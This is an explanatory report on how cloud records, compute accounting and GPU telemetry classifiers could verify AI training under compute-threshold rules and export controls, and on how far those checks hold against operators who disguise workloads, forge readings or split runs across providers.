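# Software Monitoring of AI Workloads and Its Limits Against a Determined Operator

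## What is software monitoring of AI workloads, and whom does it watch?

Software monitoring of AI workloads is the use of computer programs to find out what AI chips are doing and, in some schemes, to stop them. A workload is a computing job on particular hardware, such as training a model or serving a finished model to users. Most proposals begin with a rule about training. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical one, which requires developers to notify the government before training a model with more than a set amount of computation.

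Suppose such a rule is in force, and a company runs a hall of ten thousand AI chips without having notified anyone. Its declaration, meaning its own statement of what the chips are doing, is that they answer questions for chatbot users. The verifier, the party that has to check this statement, may be a cloud provider, a regulator or another state. It can't check the statement by walking through the hall, because a rack of chips looks much the same whatever it computes. It could ask for a program on the machines that reports their activity, but the company owns the machines and controls the software underneath that program.

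### Why anyone wants to know

Legal rules use computation because people can count it, unlike danger. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat the size of a training run as a rough proxy for danger because nobody can yet say in general which AI development is dangerous, and large runs seem a fair indicator for now. US Executive Order 14110 contained a reporting threshold of this kind until its repeal in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have enacted their own frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. A compute threshold has little force unless someone can tell when a run has crossed it.

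Export controls are another reason to monitor AI workloads. The United States restricts sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and the restrictions affect harmless buyers as well as military ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some of these country-wide bans.

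An international agreement would place the heaviest demands on monitoring, because states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot confirm that rivals are doing the same. Baker and colleagues consider activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, which excludes hobbyists and small laboratories. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, describes what states could do if they do not trust the monitoring. They could open all their workloads to each other or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, which would also end the chips' useful and profitable work. A monitoring scheme that nobody has broken can therefore still fail if the parties think somebody probably could break it.

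### Chips, training and inference

The chips are mostly GPUs, or graphics processing units. An ordinary processor has a few cores that can each do varied work, while a GPU has thousands of simpler units that perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. This suits AI models, which mostly multiply big tables of numbers, called matrices. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which matrix multiplication makes up over 90 percent of the arithmetic in large language models. This is true of both training and everyday use, so a verifier cannot tell them apart just by detecting matrix multiplication.

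Training and inference differ in what they do to the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. In inference, an input passes through the weights to produce an output, and the weights don't change. Training starts with the same step, called the forward pass. A backward pass then works out how each weight contributed to the error, and an update changes the weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference for each token (a word or a fragment of one).

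This is a real physical difference, but a verifier cannot tell training from serving by total arithmetic alone. A hall that serves three times as many tokens as another hall trains on will do about the same amount of arithmetic, so the verifier needs either the number of tokens or some feature in the pattern of the work. Some cases are also borderline. Fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model with a smaller set of data, counts as training because it changes the weights, but a rule about large runs may not cover it.

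### The layers of software

Several layers of software sit between a training program and the chip it runs on. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes them. When a machine starts, firmware initializes the hardware and loads the next stage, and eventually the kernel, the core of the operating system, takes control of memory and devices. In a cloud, a program called the hypervisor also divides one physical server into several virtual machines, each with a guest operating system that behaves as if it had the computer to itself. Applications load last and have the fewest privileges. A GPU adds its own firmware and a driver, which passes work to the chip and returns readings from it. NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* explains that some GPUs have a small extra processor for start-up and management tasks, which uses firmware files that come with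 the driver.

Cloud companies publish who is responsible for what. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon's cloud business manages everything from the host operating system and the virtualization layer down to the building, while the customer manages the guest operating system and the applications. For a rented virtual machine with a GPU, the division looks roughly like this:

| Layer | What it does | Who controls it |
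|---|---|---|
| Application | Trains or runs the model | Customer |
| Guest operating system | Manages programs, memory and devices inside the virtual machine | Customer |
| GPU driver | Sends work to the GPU and returns readings | Whoever manages the operating system that contains it |
| Hypervisor and host operating system | Divide the server among virtual machines | Cloud provider |
| Firmware | Starts the hardware and manages it at the lowest level | The manufacturer writes it; the provider installs it |

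The order of the rows matters because whoever controls a layer can interfere with the layers above it and decide what information reaches them. Gloria Z notes that the hypervisor can normally read the memory of every guest. An application cannot read the hypervisor's memory. A monitoring program is an application or, at most, part of an operating system, so the accuracy of its reports depends on every layer below it.

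### What the monitoring software does

Software might monitor AI tasks, analyse the code that chips execute, and restrict certain operations, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025).

Software monitors tasks mostly by classifying them. A workload classifier is a program that infers a workload's type from measurements, commonly from telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself. Rahman and Tajdari use nine such readings, including power draw, temperature and memory use, and sample them once a second. A program running in an operating system collects the readings through the driver. The classifier can run elsewhere, even on the verifier's own computer. The classifier doesn't need access to the model, the training data or the code, which is a large part of its appeal to companies that want to protect their secrets.

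Code inspection requires much more access, and it has to happen where the code is readable. *Seeing is believing* (2025), a paper about finding wasted effort in GPU computing, describes cloud operators as having full access to the host hardware but no view of the workload. The diagnostic tools it reviews hook into the customer's own functions and libraries, so an operator could use them only if customers agreed to run a software image that the operator supplied. A hypervisor can read guest memory in some cases, but it is hard to reconstruct a readable program from raw memory. Heim and colleagues report that cloud providers typically cannot inspect customers' code and data, by design.

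Software can restrict who gets machines or what those machines do. A provider's scheduling software, which assigns machines to customers, can deny a customer access. A driver or firmware could in principle block particular operations, such as fast communication with too many other chips. A block in the application will not work, since the customer can edit the application.

Barnett and colleagues warn that software "may be easier to subvert than other methods". They also gave it their lowest grade for technical readiness, which they define as lacking even functional prototypes. That grade is now out of date for classification, because Rahman and Tajdari have built a classifier and tested it against adversaries on nine GPU models. How seriously to take the warning about subversion, though, depends on who is trying to subvert the software.

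### Tenants and operators

A tenant is a customer who rents computing and does not control the host machine. An operator owns or runs the hardware and controls its privileged software. Rahman and Tajdari design their tests around these two roles. Their tenant wants to hide training from the cloud provider by disguising it as something else, and controls only its own programs. Their operator wants to hide training from an outside regulator, and controls the full software stack and usually the building.

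Who does the monitoring depends on who is being monitored. A cloud provider can monitor a tenant from layers of the system that the tenant cannot reach. When the operator is the one being monitored, the verifier is an outsider, and any software it installs runs on top of layers that belong to the operator.

How much of the software a customer controls depends on the contract. A tenant on a virtual machine normally manages the guest operating system, which may contain the GPU driver. Some customers rent "bare metal", a whole server without the provider's hypervisor. According to Heim and colleagues, these customers are responsible for all the software, while the provider keeps control of the network. A bare-metal tenant therefore has almost as much control over the server's software as an operator, and the provider has to rely on what it can observe from outside the server.

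A more serious complication is that many AI developers run their own data centers. The developer and provider are then essentially the same entity, and Heim and colleagues point out that they may have an incentive to collude, which weakens the independent check a separate cloud provider would supply. Rules on large training runs mainly concern frontier developers, so this problem affects a good part of the activity those rules cover.

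### What "determined" means

Most operators will not sabotage anything. A determined operator is one that puts money, skill and time into evading the rules, perhaps with a government's backing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a five-level scale of attackers from RAND, an American research organization, which gives a sense of how widely these resources can vary. The lowest level is one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The middle level is about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. The highest is a thousand specialists, some with knowledge years ahead of anything public, who have years to work, up to $1 billion and the infrastructure and legal cover of a state.

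RAND designed the scale for thieves who have to break in to get a company's secrets. An operator already has access to the building, can open the servers, and can practise on identical machines for as long as it likes. This makes it more dangerous than a thief with the same budget, so the scale, if anything, understates the threat from an operator.

Scher and Thiergart set their standard at the top of this range. They consider the most advanced state actors, with physical access to the chips and potentially billions of dollars to spend on defeating the verification. They want mechanisms that make cheating orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. They accept that weaker measures can still be useful, especially in combination. A measure that made cheating 30 percent more expensive, for example, would deter a company that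 watches its margins but would hardly trouble a state that thinks its security is at stake.

### Disguise and forgery

An operator can cheat the monitoring through disguise or forgery. Disguise means changing the real work so that accurate readings look innocent. Forgery means reporting false readings, or replaying old ones, while other work runs.

Electricity meters show the difference between disguising an activity and falsifying its measurement. Suppose a town bans pottery kilns on a residential street and checks meter readings to find them. One potter fires at low heat, a little every night, so that her bill resembles that of a house with electric heating. Her meter is accurate, but the town draws the wrong conclusion from it. Her neighbor has tampered with his meter so that it repeats last winter's figures, which lets him fire as hot as he likes. Better analysis of the readings may well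 catch the first potter, whose disguise also makes her firings slow and awkward. It won't catch the neighbor unless he fakes his figures badly. To deal with him, the town needs a seal on his meter or its own meter in the street.

The technical literature describes both kinds of cheating, though not always under these names. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, observe that a GPU's own telemetry "can be spoofed or replayed", which is forgery. Their experiments also cover an operator who reshapes the training program, which is disguise. Monfared and colleagues write that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs. Forgery can also happen later in the chain, where Rahman and Tajdari list swapping in innocent telemetry while the data is on its way to the verifier and replacing the classifier with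 one that approves everything.

A tenant on an ordinary virtual machine can disguise its work, but it would have to break out of the virtual machine to forge the readings that the provider collects from below. An operator can do both, and it has little reason to disguise its work when forging the readings leaves the training run at full speed. Rahman and Tajdari's results for operators assume chips with special protection that stops anyone from altering the readings. Without it, they write, an adversary with privileged software "simply returns forged values". Chipmakers already offer some steps toward this protection, including secure boot, which lets only approved system software start, and attestation, in which the chip signs a report of what software it loaded.

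The answer to nearly every question about software monitoring therefore depends on whether a cheater can only disguise a workload or can also forge the monitor's readings. A classifier that catches 99 percent of disguised training has achieved a meaningful result, but that figure doesn't measure how well it would work if the readings were false.

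## What can a cloud provider learn from its own records?

A cloud provider assigns chips to each tenant, knows when the rental began and bills for the hours. A tenant therefore can't easily lie about how many chips it has, although it can lie about what they are doing. Because cloud companies already keep these records for commercial reasons, they can do some monitoring without installing any new program on the customer's machines.

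Heim and colleagues designed a regulatory scheme around these records. Providers would secure models and data against theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing, verify what those customers declare, and cut off customers who break the rules. Governments already give similar work to banks, which check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, and to airlines, which keep passenger records and refuse to board some people.

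Record keeping is the easiest of these jobs, since a provider only has to store the data and produce it when the law requires. Verification means checking whether a customer's claims match its recorded use. If a customer says it trained several small models rather than one large one, for example, the provider would check whether the pattern of use is consistent with that.

### What the records reveal

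To find out what records providers keep, Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small companies and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The records fall into roughly five groups, which differ in how much they reveal and how easily a customer can tamper with them.

| Record | What it can reveal | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
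| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes, customers can fake much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer can have done | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Whether the chips are busy and whether they share one job | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Activity of the chips' cores and memory | Whether the load is steady, as in training, or variable, as in serving users | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
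| Code, data and training settings | What exactly the customer runs | Unclear, and providers do not normally collect it |

A provider can learn something about a customer's plans even from the order for chips. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Department of Commerce, noted that customers who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips in one cluster with very fast connections. A company that serves a finished model may need as many chips, but it can spread them over several sites because each copy of the model needs fast connections only within a small group of chips.

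Network traffic also helps distinguish training from inference. During training, most communication stays inside the cluster and comes in regular bursts as the chips share their updates to the model. Inference sends a steady flow of replies to many internet addresses. This flow tends to slow at night, when fewer people are asking questions, whereas training traffic doesn't depend on user demand.

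Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider first list the few hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. It would collect labeled examples of different workloads on those configurations and use them to set thresholds or train a classifier. Customers who rent one of the configurations would declare their intended use, and the provider would compare the declaration with the measurements and follow up on doubtful cases. Earlier research classifiers reached about 95 percent accuracy, but Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

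Most of these clues reflect how developers train models today, and they will change with new algorithms and chips. A customer can also change them on purpose. Heim and colleagues think the lost efficiency might make many disguises too expensive for a run that already costs tens of millions of dollars. A government-backed customer might still pay for them.

Some rules depend on facts that these records don't contain. Executive Order 14110, for example, had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A provider can't tell from a bill or a power reading whether a model was trained on gene sequences or text.

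### Adding up the compute

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer has used. The provider doesn't need to know what the customer was doing, because the customer's total is an upper limit on the size of any single job. If that total is below the legal threshold, no job the customer ran on that provider's machines can have crossed it.

The calculation is short:

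operations = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. It is always below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Executive Order 14110 used a threshold of 10^26 operations. If a chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 percent utilization, it does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so a run at the threshold needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so a customer would need about 32,000 chips to finish the run in that time.

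The answer moves a good deal with utilization:

| Utilization | Chip-seconds for 10^26 operations | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 × 10^11 | 12,900 |
| 50% | 2.0 × 10^11 | 25,700 |
| 40% | 2.5 × 10^11 | 32,200 |
| 30% | 3.3 × 10^11 | 42,900 |
| 20% | 5.0 × 10^11 | 64,300 |

Heim and Egan arrive at the same amount of chip time, with 48,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips running for 60 days at 40 percent utilization. At $5 per chip-hour, they put the cost at $350 million or more. Heim and colleagues estimate 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization, which is nearly twice as much chip time for the same run. The lower utilization explains only a small part of the gap. The rest comes from the assumed speed of the chip, which works out to about 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second. Chips also work faster with less precise numbers, so a provider has to decide which number format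 its "peak speed" refers to. An estimate can therefore be off by a factor of two even when nobody is trying to cheat.

This matters most for customers whose usage is near the threshold. Suppose a company rents 20,000 chips for 90 days. At 40 percent utilization, it would perform about 6 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold, but at full speed it would perform 1.6 × 10^26. Crossing the threshold would require 64 percent utilization. That is well above the figures either paper assumes for a real run, but the provider can't rule it out from the bill alone.

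Measurements from the machines can narrow the range. Counters in a chip record how many instructions it has executed, and the flow of data to and from memory gives another estimate. Power readings also help, although power use isn't proportional to the work done. All of these measurements are taken closer to the customer's software than billing records are, and on a bare-metal server the provider may have trouble collecting the chip-level readings at all.

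Compute accounting is also more useful when the provider can subtract work it has identified. For example, a customer with 40,000 chips for 90 days has enough compute for a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilization. If the provider can establish that half the chips only served users, the remaining 20,000 could not have reached the threshold for a forbidden run at that utilization. But if about 12,000 of the chips identified as serving were actually training, the customer had enough compute to reach it.

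A provider can do this arithmetic while the job is still running. Heim and Egan recommend warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. In a steady 90-day run, those warnings would come on days 45 and 72, leaving 18 days between the second warning and the violation.

### Splitting a run to stay below the threshold

In compute structuring, a developer divides a training run among several accounts or providers so that no single record crosses the threshold. The practice resembles what regulators call structuring in banking. Banks in the United States have to report large cash transactions, and some customers respond by breaking one large deposit into several small ones.

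The parts of a divided run can follow one another, with each provider continuing from the partly trained weights that the last one produced, or they can run at the same time and exchange updates. If the run of 32,000 chips for 90 days were divided in sequence among four providers, each would see 32,000 chips for about 22 days and a total of 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold. Each provider's rate of computation would still be that of a full-sized run, which is why Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate as well as the total.

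They also think that a well-chosen threshold makes structuring harder. A new generation of models generally needs about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer of the next one would have to divide its run among more than ten providers, and there may not be that many with enough chips. This is a good argument for the largest runs, but a developer whose run is only slightly over the threshold could get below it by using two providers.

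The providers have to compare customer records to catch that developer. Heim and Egan suggest a cryptographic technique, private set intersection, which lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Providers could use it to learn that a customer close to the threshold is also renting a lot of computing elsewhere. Competition law complicates this, because rival companies would be exchanging information about their customers.

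Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, turn these suggestions into a procedure. (Fist was also a lead author on the Heim paper.) They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that each verifies its customers' identities and records the chips, time, computation, bandwidth and outside traffic of every job. Providers would share information about large jobs and their owners with one another or with a central body, perhaps using code numbers instead of names. Seferis and Fist consider this sharing technically easy but politically hard.

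The paper also assumes that the developer is in a hurry and wouldn't accept a training run longer than 18 months. A typical frontier run takes about 100 days. Secret training would still be possible under the method, but the paper counts it as a success if a cheater has to spread the work over three years or more, because the rest of the field will have moved on by then.

The provider first classifies each job. If the customer declares it as training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise the provider checks the job's total computation, computation per second, and bandwidth between machines against a threshold for each. A job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, one that exceeds only one or two counts as "potentially training", and one that exceeds none counts as neither. The threshold for total computation has to be much lower than the legal one, because a large training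 run can be split into smaller jobs. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the figure in the executive order.

The program then combines each customer's suspicious jobs over every possible stretch of time. It adds up jobs that run one after another, jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, and combinations of the two. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the rate is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years, the program lists the customer for inspection.

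The second condition covers any customer that keeps more than roughly 2,600 of the worked example's chips busy, because 10^26 operations over three years is about 10^18 operations per second. Exceeding one threshold is enough to make a customer's work "potentially training", so even a company that only runs a popular chatbot would qualify. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms, reasoning that few companies operate at this scale and that an unnecessary inspection is better than a missed training run. Their position becomes harder to defend as more companies rent thousands of chips.

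They consider three ways to evade the method and argue that each fails. Sequential splitting fails because the rate of computation stays the same however many accounts the developer uses. Parallel splitting fails because the parts have to exchange updates about as large as the model itself, normally after every training step. Disguising the job, which they call masking, fails because fake activity can only add to the job's computation, speed and bandwidth.

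The argument about masking is too strong. Fake activity can only add to the activity a provider records, but a developer can also switch to a training method that needs far less bandwidth. Total computation is much harder to hide, though, and a job needs to exceed only one threshold to attract attention, so the conclusion may still be correct.

The argument about sequential splitting works only if the providers know that the accounts belong to the same customer. Customers can falsify much of their identifying information and rent through shell companies, so Heim and Egan would require details of a customer's key personnel and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control a company). For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest investigating them as banks investigate risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports. There are few customers of this size,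 so thorough checks are at least affordable.

Seferis and Fist reasoned through each scenario but did not test any of them on real or simulated workloads. They therefore have no measured detection or false-positive rates to support their conclusion that detection is "likely feasible".

Seferis and Fist worry most that decentralized training could defeat the method. In this kind of training, distant groups of chips work on one model and communicate only occasionally. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 reduced communication about 500-fold, but they used only four servers with eight chips each and models of at most a billion parameters, so Seferis and Fist doubt that the result carries over to frontier models. They add that even a thousandth of the normal traffic would be a large amount, and that it would flow at regular intervals.

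Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, and training takes 100,000 steps. Sending the whole model after every step would move 200,000 terabytes. A 500-fold reduction would leave 400 terabytes, or about 50 megabytes per second over 90 days. A provider that meters traffic will have a record of this, but may not notice it if the customer also moves a lot of other data. If developers could train separate parts of a model almost independently and join them at the end, there would be hardly any traffic, and Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail. They think regulators might need hardware attestation in that case.

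Better algorithms are a slower threat to computing thresholds. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 10^25 in two years. Regulators can lower the thresholds, but each reduction covers more customers who have done nothing wrong. Removing the safeguards from a published model takes so little computing that no threshold of this kind would catch it.

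The procedure can only add up jobs that a provider has first marked as possible training. Crude thresholds will mark nearly every large customer, which leaves the inspectors with a long list. A provider could shorten the list by using a finer classifier to rule out jobs that aren't training, but any training job the classifier mistakes for inference will be left out of the total. Detecting structuring therefore works only if each provider can classify its own workloads. If one large provider can't or won't, the others cannot see the jobs it misses.

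### What the law requires of providers

Hardly any of this scheme is law. U.S. rules now focus less on what customers train and more on who they are.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came closest to the scheme. It called for rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their services to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. It also required owners of clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or 100,000 of the chips in the worked example, to report the clusters' existence and location. A cluster of 32,000 chips could therefore have trained a reportable model while staying below the cluster threshold. American developers had to report their own large runs, but the order included no procedure for checking those reports.

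In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed rules to carry out the part about foreign customers. The rules would have required providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs, verifying who their foreign customers were and who owned them. The department had not finalized the rules when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the revocation removed the basis for the reports on AI training.

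Export controls have since brought back customer identification. For years these controls covered the sale of a chip but not the rental of its computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, traces that position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which the government reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them in another country.

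A first change was a rule on selling chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China, in force since January 15, 2026. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes it as a move from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review under strict conditions. One condition, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, is that the applicant must describe how the buyer will identify its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access, and list the intended cloud users in certain countries.

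The larger change is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Department of Commerce. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for advanced chips when the party exporting or transferring them knows that they will go to a data center supplying "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centers have to investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them. Those that already supplied such companies have 90 days to obtain a license if they want to continue.

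Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. The chip in the worked example would score 16,000 with 16-bit numbers, so the threshold corresponds to about 750 chips. At 40 percent utilization, they would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The rule therefore applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model in a useful amount of time.

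The new rule also concerns the capacity that a customer can use, whereas the executive order concerned the computation that a training run consumed. A provider can establish capacity from its contracts without classifying any workload. The one exception involves commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, which are exempt from the license requirement. A provider that relies on this exemption has to know something about what its customer's chips are doing.

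The rule addresses a simple form of structuring. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers count together toward the threshold if they share resources and work as a unified whole, and that a data center may need a license if it takes on such customers after the chips arrive. But the rule doesn't add up what one company rents from several unconnected providers. It also depends on nationality, so it doesn't apply to an American company that rents chips to train a model of any size.

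### Developers with their own data centers

A cloud bill is fairly good evidence of how many hours a customer used, because the provider loses money if the bill is too low and the customer will complain if it is too high. This check is missing when a developer trains on its own chips. The company may still keep detailed internal accounts, but nobody loses money if an entry is false.

Heim and colleagues include in-house data centers among the "providers" in their scheme to keep developers from escaping the rules by calling their computing internal. To make up for the missing independent check, they suggest spot checks, direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licenses for operating large data centers. They also mention antitrust measures against the closest partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies.

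One of their proposals is to require companies by law to report every sale and transfer of advanced chips. A regulator could then work out how many chips a developer owned without asking the developer. That number puts an upper limit on the developer's computing, and a small company's limit might be low enough to rule out a large training run. For a frontier developer, the number wouldn't show whether such a run had taken place. A company with 100,000 chips could spend 90 days carrying out three training runs of 10^26 operations each or answering chatbot users' questions.

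## Can telemetry reveal training, even when it is disguised?

Telemetry might show whether a chip is training a model, which billing records can't. Training involves several operations that serving a finished model does not, and some of them affect simple readings such as power draw and memory use.

### Why training leaves a trace

Training can be revealed by two steps that inference lacks: the backward pass and the optimizer update, which changes the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current flowing into an NVIDIA H200 and found the update especially easy to recognize. They expect memory speed to limit the chip during the update, which would explain why its power dips briefly then.

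The amount of arithmetic differs too. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a paper on how language models search for answers, uses the standard estimate that a forward pass takes two operations per weight for each token. With the backward pass at twice that cost, a model with N weights needs:

inference = 2N operations per token

training = 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token

A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations to process a token and 4.2 × 10^11 to train on it. The optimizer update adds little because it happens once per batch of text rather than once per token.

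Large training runs also use power in a regular cycle. The chips compute, then exchange their results before the next step can start. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model of this cycle based on published measurements. In the model, the cycle repeats about once a second. The chips compute at high power for 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and their power falls by about 30 percent while they communicate. Because all the chips do this at the same time, the rises and falls add up across the data center.

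Serving users has no such steady rhythm. The software adds and removes requests at every step, so the work per step keeps changing. New prompts also arrive at irregular times, and each one causes a short burst of heavy arithmetic.

Neither pattern is entirely reliable. One overheated chip or congested cable delays all the other chips in a training run, so the rhythm drifts over minutes and hours. Some genuine inference is also regular. A company that runs a finished model over a large archive of documents repeats the same forward pass batch after batch, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that such jobs may resemble training. The training rhythm is faint on a single chip, which has no others to wait for. Kimpson and colleagues found that it changed the power draw of one NVIDIA A100 by only a few watts out of about 370.

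The sampling rate also matters. A monitor needs at least two readings per cycle to follow a rhythm, so one that samples once a second can't directly follow a one-second cycle. It has to rely on slower or less direct effects, such as how memory fills up or how much the power varies from one reading to the next.

### What energy use can tell a verifier

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use is the one sign of training a cheater can't remove. They write that training uses three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. A cheater can change when that energy is used or train less, but can't make training and inference use equal energy per token while still updating the weights.

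As with total arithmetic, though, the verifier can't tell training from inference by energy use without knowing the number of tokens. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the chip in the earlier compute-accounting example could train a model of 70 billion weights on about 950 tokens per second or run its forward pass on about 2,900.

The verifier could ask the operator for the number of tokens, but the operator is the party it is checking. It could instead estimate the number from the replies that leave the building. This would miss a lot of legitimate work, since reasoning models write long chains of thought that users never receive, and some companies generate data with models for internal use. An operator could also send out meaningless traffic to make the count look right.

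Energy use doesn't closely track the amount of arithmetic either. To generate text, a chip has to reload the model's weights from memory at every step, and *SortedRL* (2026), a paper on speeding up one kind of training, identifies this memory traffic as the main limit on speed. In training, the chip loads the weights once and uses them on many tokens together. Generating a token may therefore take more energy than processing it in the forward pass of a training step, so the ratio of training energy to inference energy per token may be well below three. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that total energy only weakly limits the possible amount of computation when an operator is trying to hide it.

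Average power is still a useful clue to training when the operator isn't hiding anything. Rahman and Tajdari cite a study of Microsoft's Azure data centers in which inference drew less power than training. That difference reflects how companies normally run the two kinds of work, though, and an operator can lower the power of a training run by slowing it down.

### Earlier classifiers

Sorting jobs by their telemetry began as a way to manage computing centers. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) gave researchers a set of hand-labeled AI training jobs and some basic classifiers to improve on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the 95 percent accuracy mentioned earlier came from classifiers trained on this kind of data, across ten model designs. But nobody who submitted those jobs was trying to hide them, and in April 2026 Ansari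 wrote that no one had yet systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion.

Cryptocurrency mining is a closer precedent because secret miners do have something to hide. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019) used hardware performance counters, which record events inside a processor, to look for mining. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the paper predicted that miners could escape detection by restricting their mining, but would lose profit. That loss is a good deterrent for miners, who only want the money, but slowing down would be a weaker deterrent for a government that wants a particular AI model and can wait longer for it.

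More detailed counters can allow more specific checks. sept-usc's *Wave*, the software for a 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues, uses them to check the size of the model a GPU is running. A customer paying for a large model could use this check to find out whether the provider has substituted a smaller one. The software's tests include claims that a model is at least, or at most, a certain size, and cases where the operator disguises the model by splitting its layers into smaller operations.

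Wave reads these counters with an NVIDIA tool for finding faults in programs. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the tool adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes. A verifier might accept this for an occasional spot check, but no data center could operate that way all day. Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave identifies kinds of inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. That figure can't be compared with a classifier's accuracy at recognizing training, because the task is different.

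### How Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier

Rahman and Tajdari chose nine counters that place almost no burden on the operator. They measure power, temperature, memory use, how busy the chip and its memory are, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer.

These readings come from 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop GPU to the B200, a large data-center chip. Training accounted for 867 runs, and 421 of those were disguised. Another 352 runs were inference, including language models, image generators and speech recognition. The remaining 185 were either idle chips or jobs such as scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The runs took about 65 hours in total, an average of less than three minutes each.

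The program divides each record into short windows, normally 30 seconds long, and calculates 166 numbers for each. Many are ordinary statistics, such as the average temperature or the spread of the power readings. Others describe change over time, such as whether memory use is climbing, how soon it levels off, and whether the power follows a pattern that repeats after 5 or 10 seconds.

A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers and votes on the answer. Rahman and Tajdari recommend using a two-stage version. The first forest uses all the numbers to classify the work as AI or not. If it is AI, a second forest classifies it as training or inference.

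Rahman and Tajdari left the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed out of the second forest's inputs because levels differ from chip to chip and because a cheater could imitate the usual levels of inference. This is sensible, but it fits poorly with their argument about energy, because the final decision about training depends mainly on the shape and timing of the readings rather than on how much power the chip used. They do, however, list cumulative energy among the features that helped catch the hardest disguises.

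Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether a simpler measure, arithmetic intensity, could identify training without any history. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. It is high in training, where the chip uses each loaded weight on many tokens, and low when a chip generates text for a few users. They ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100, choosing difficult cases, and 101 had arithmetic intensities within the range of training.

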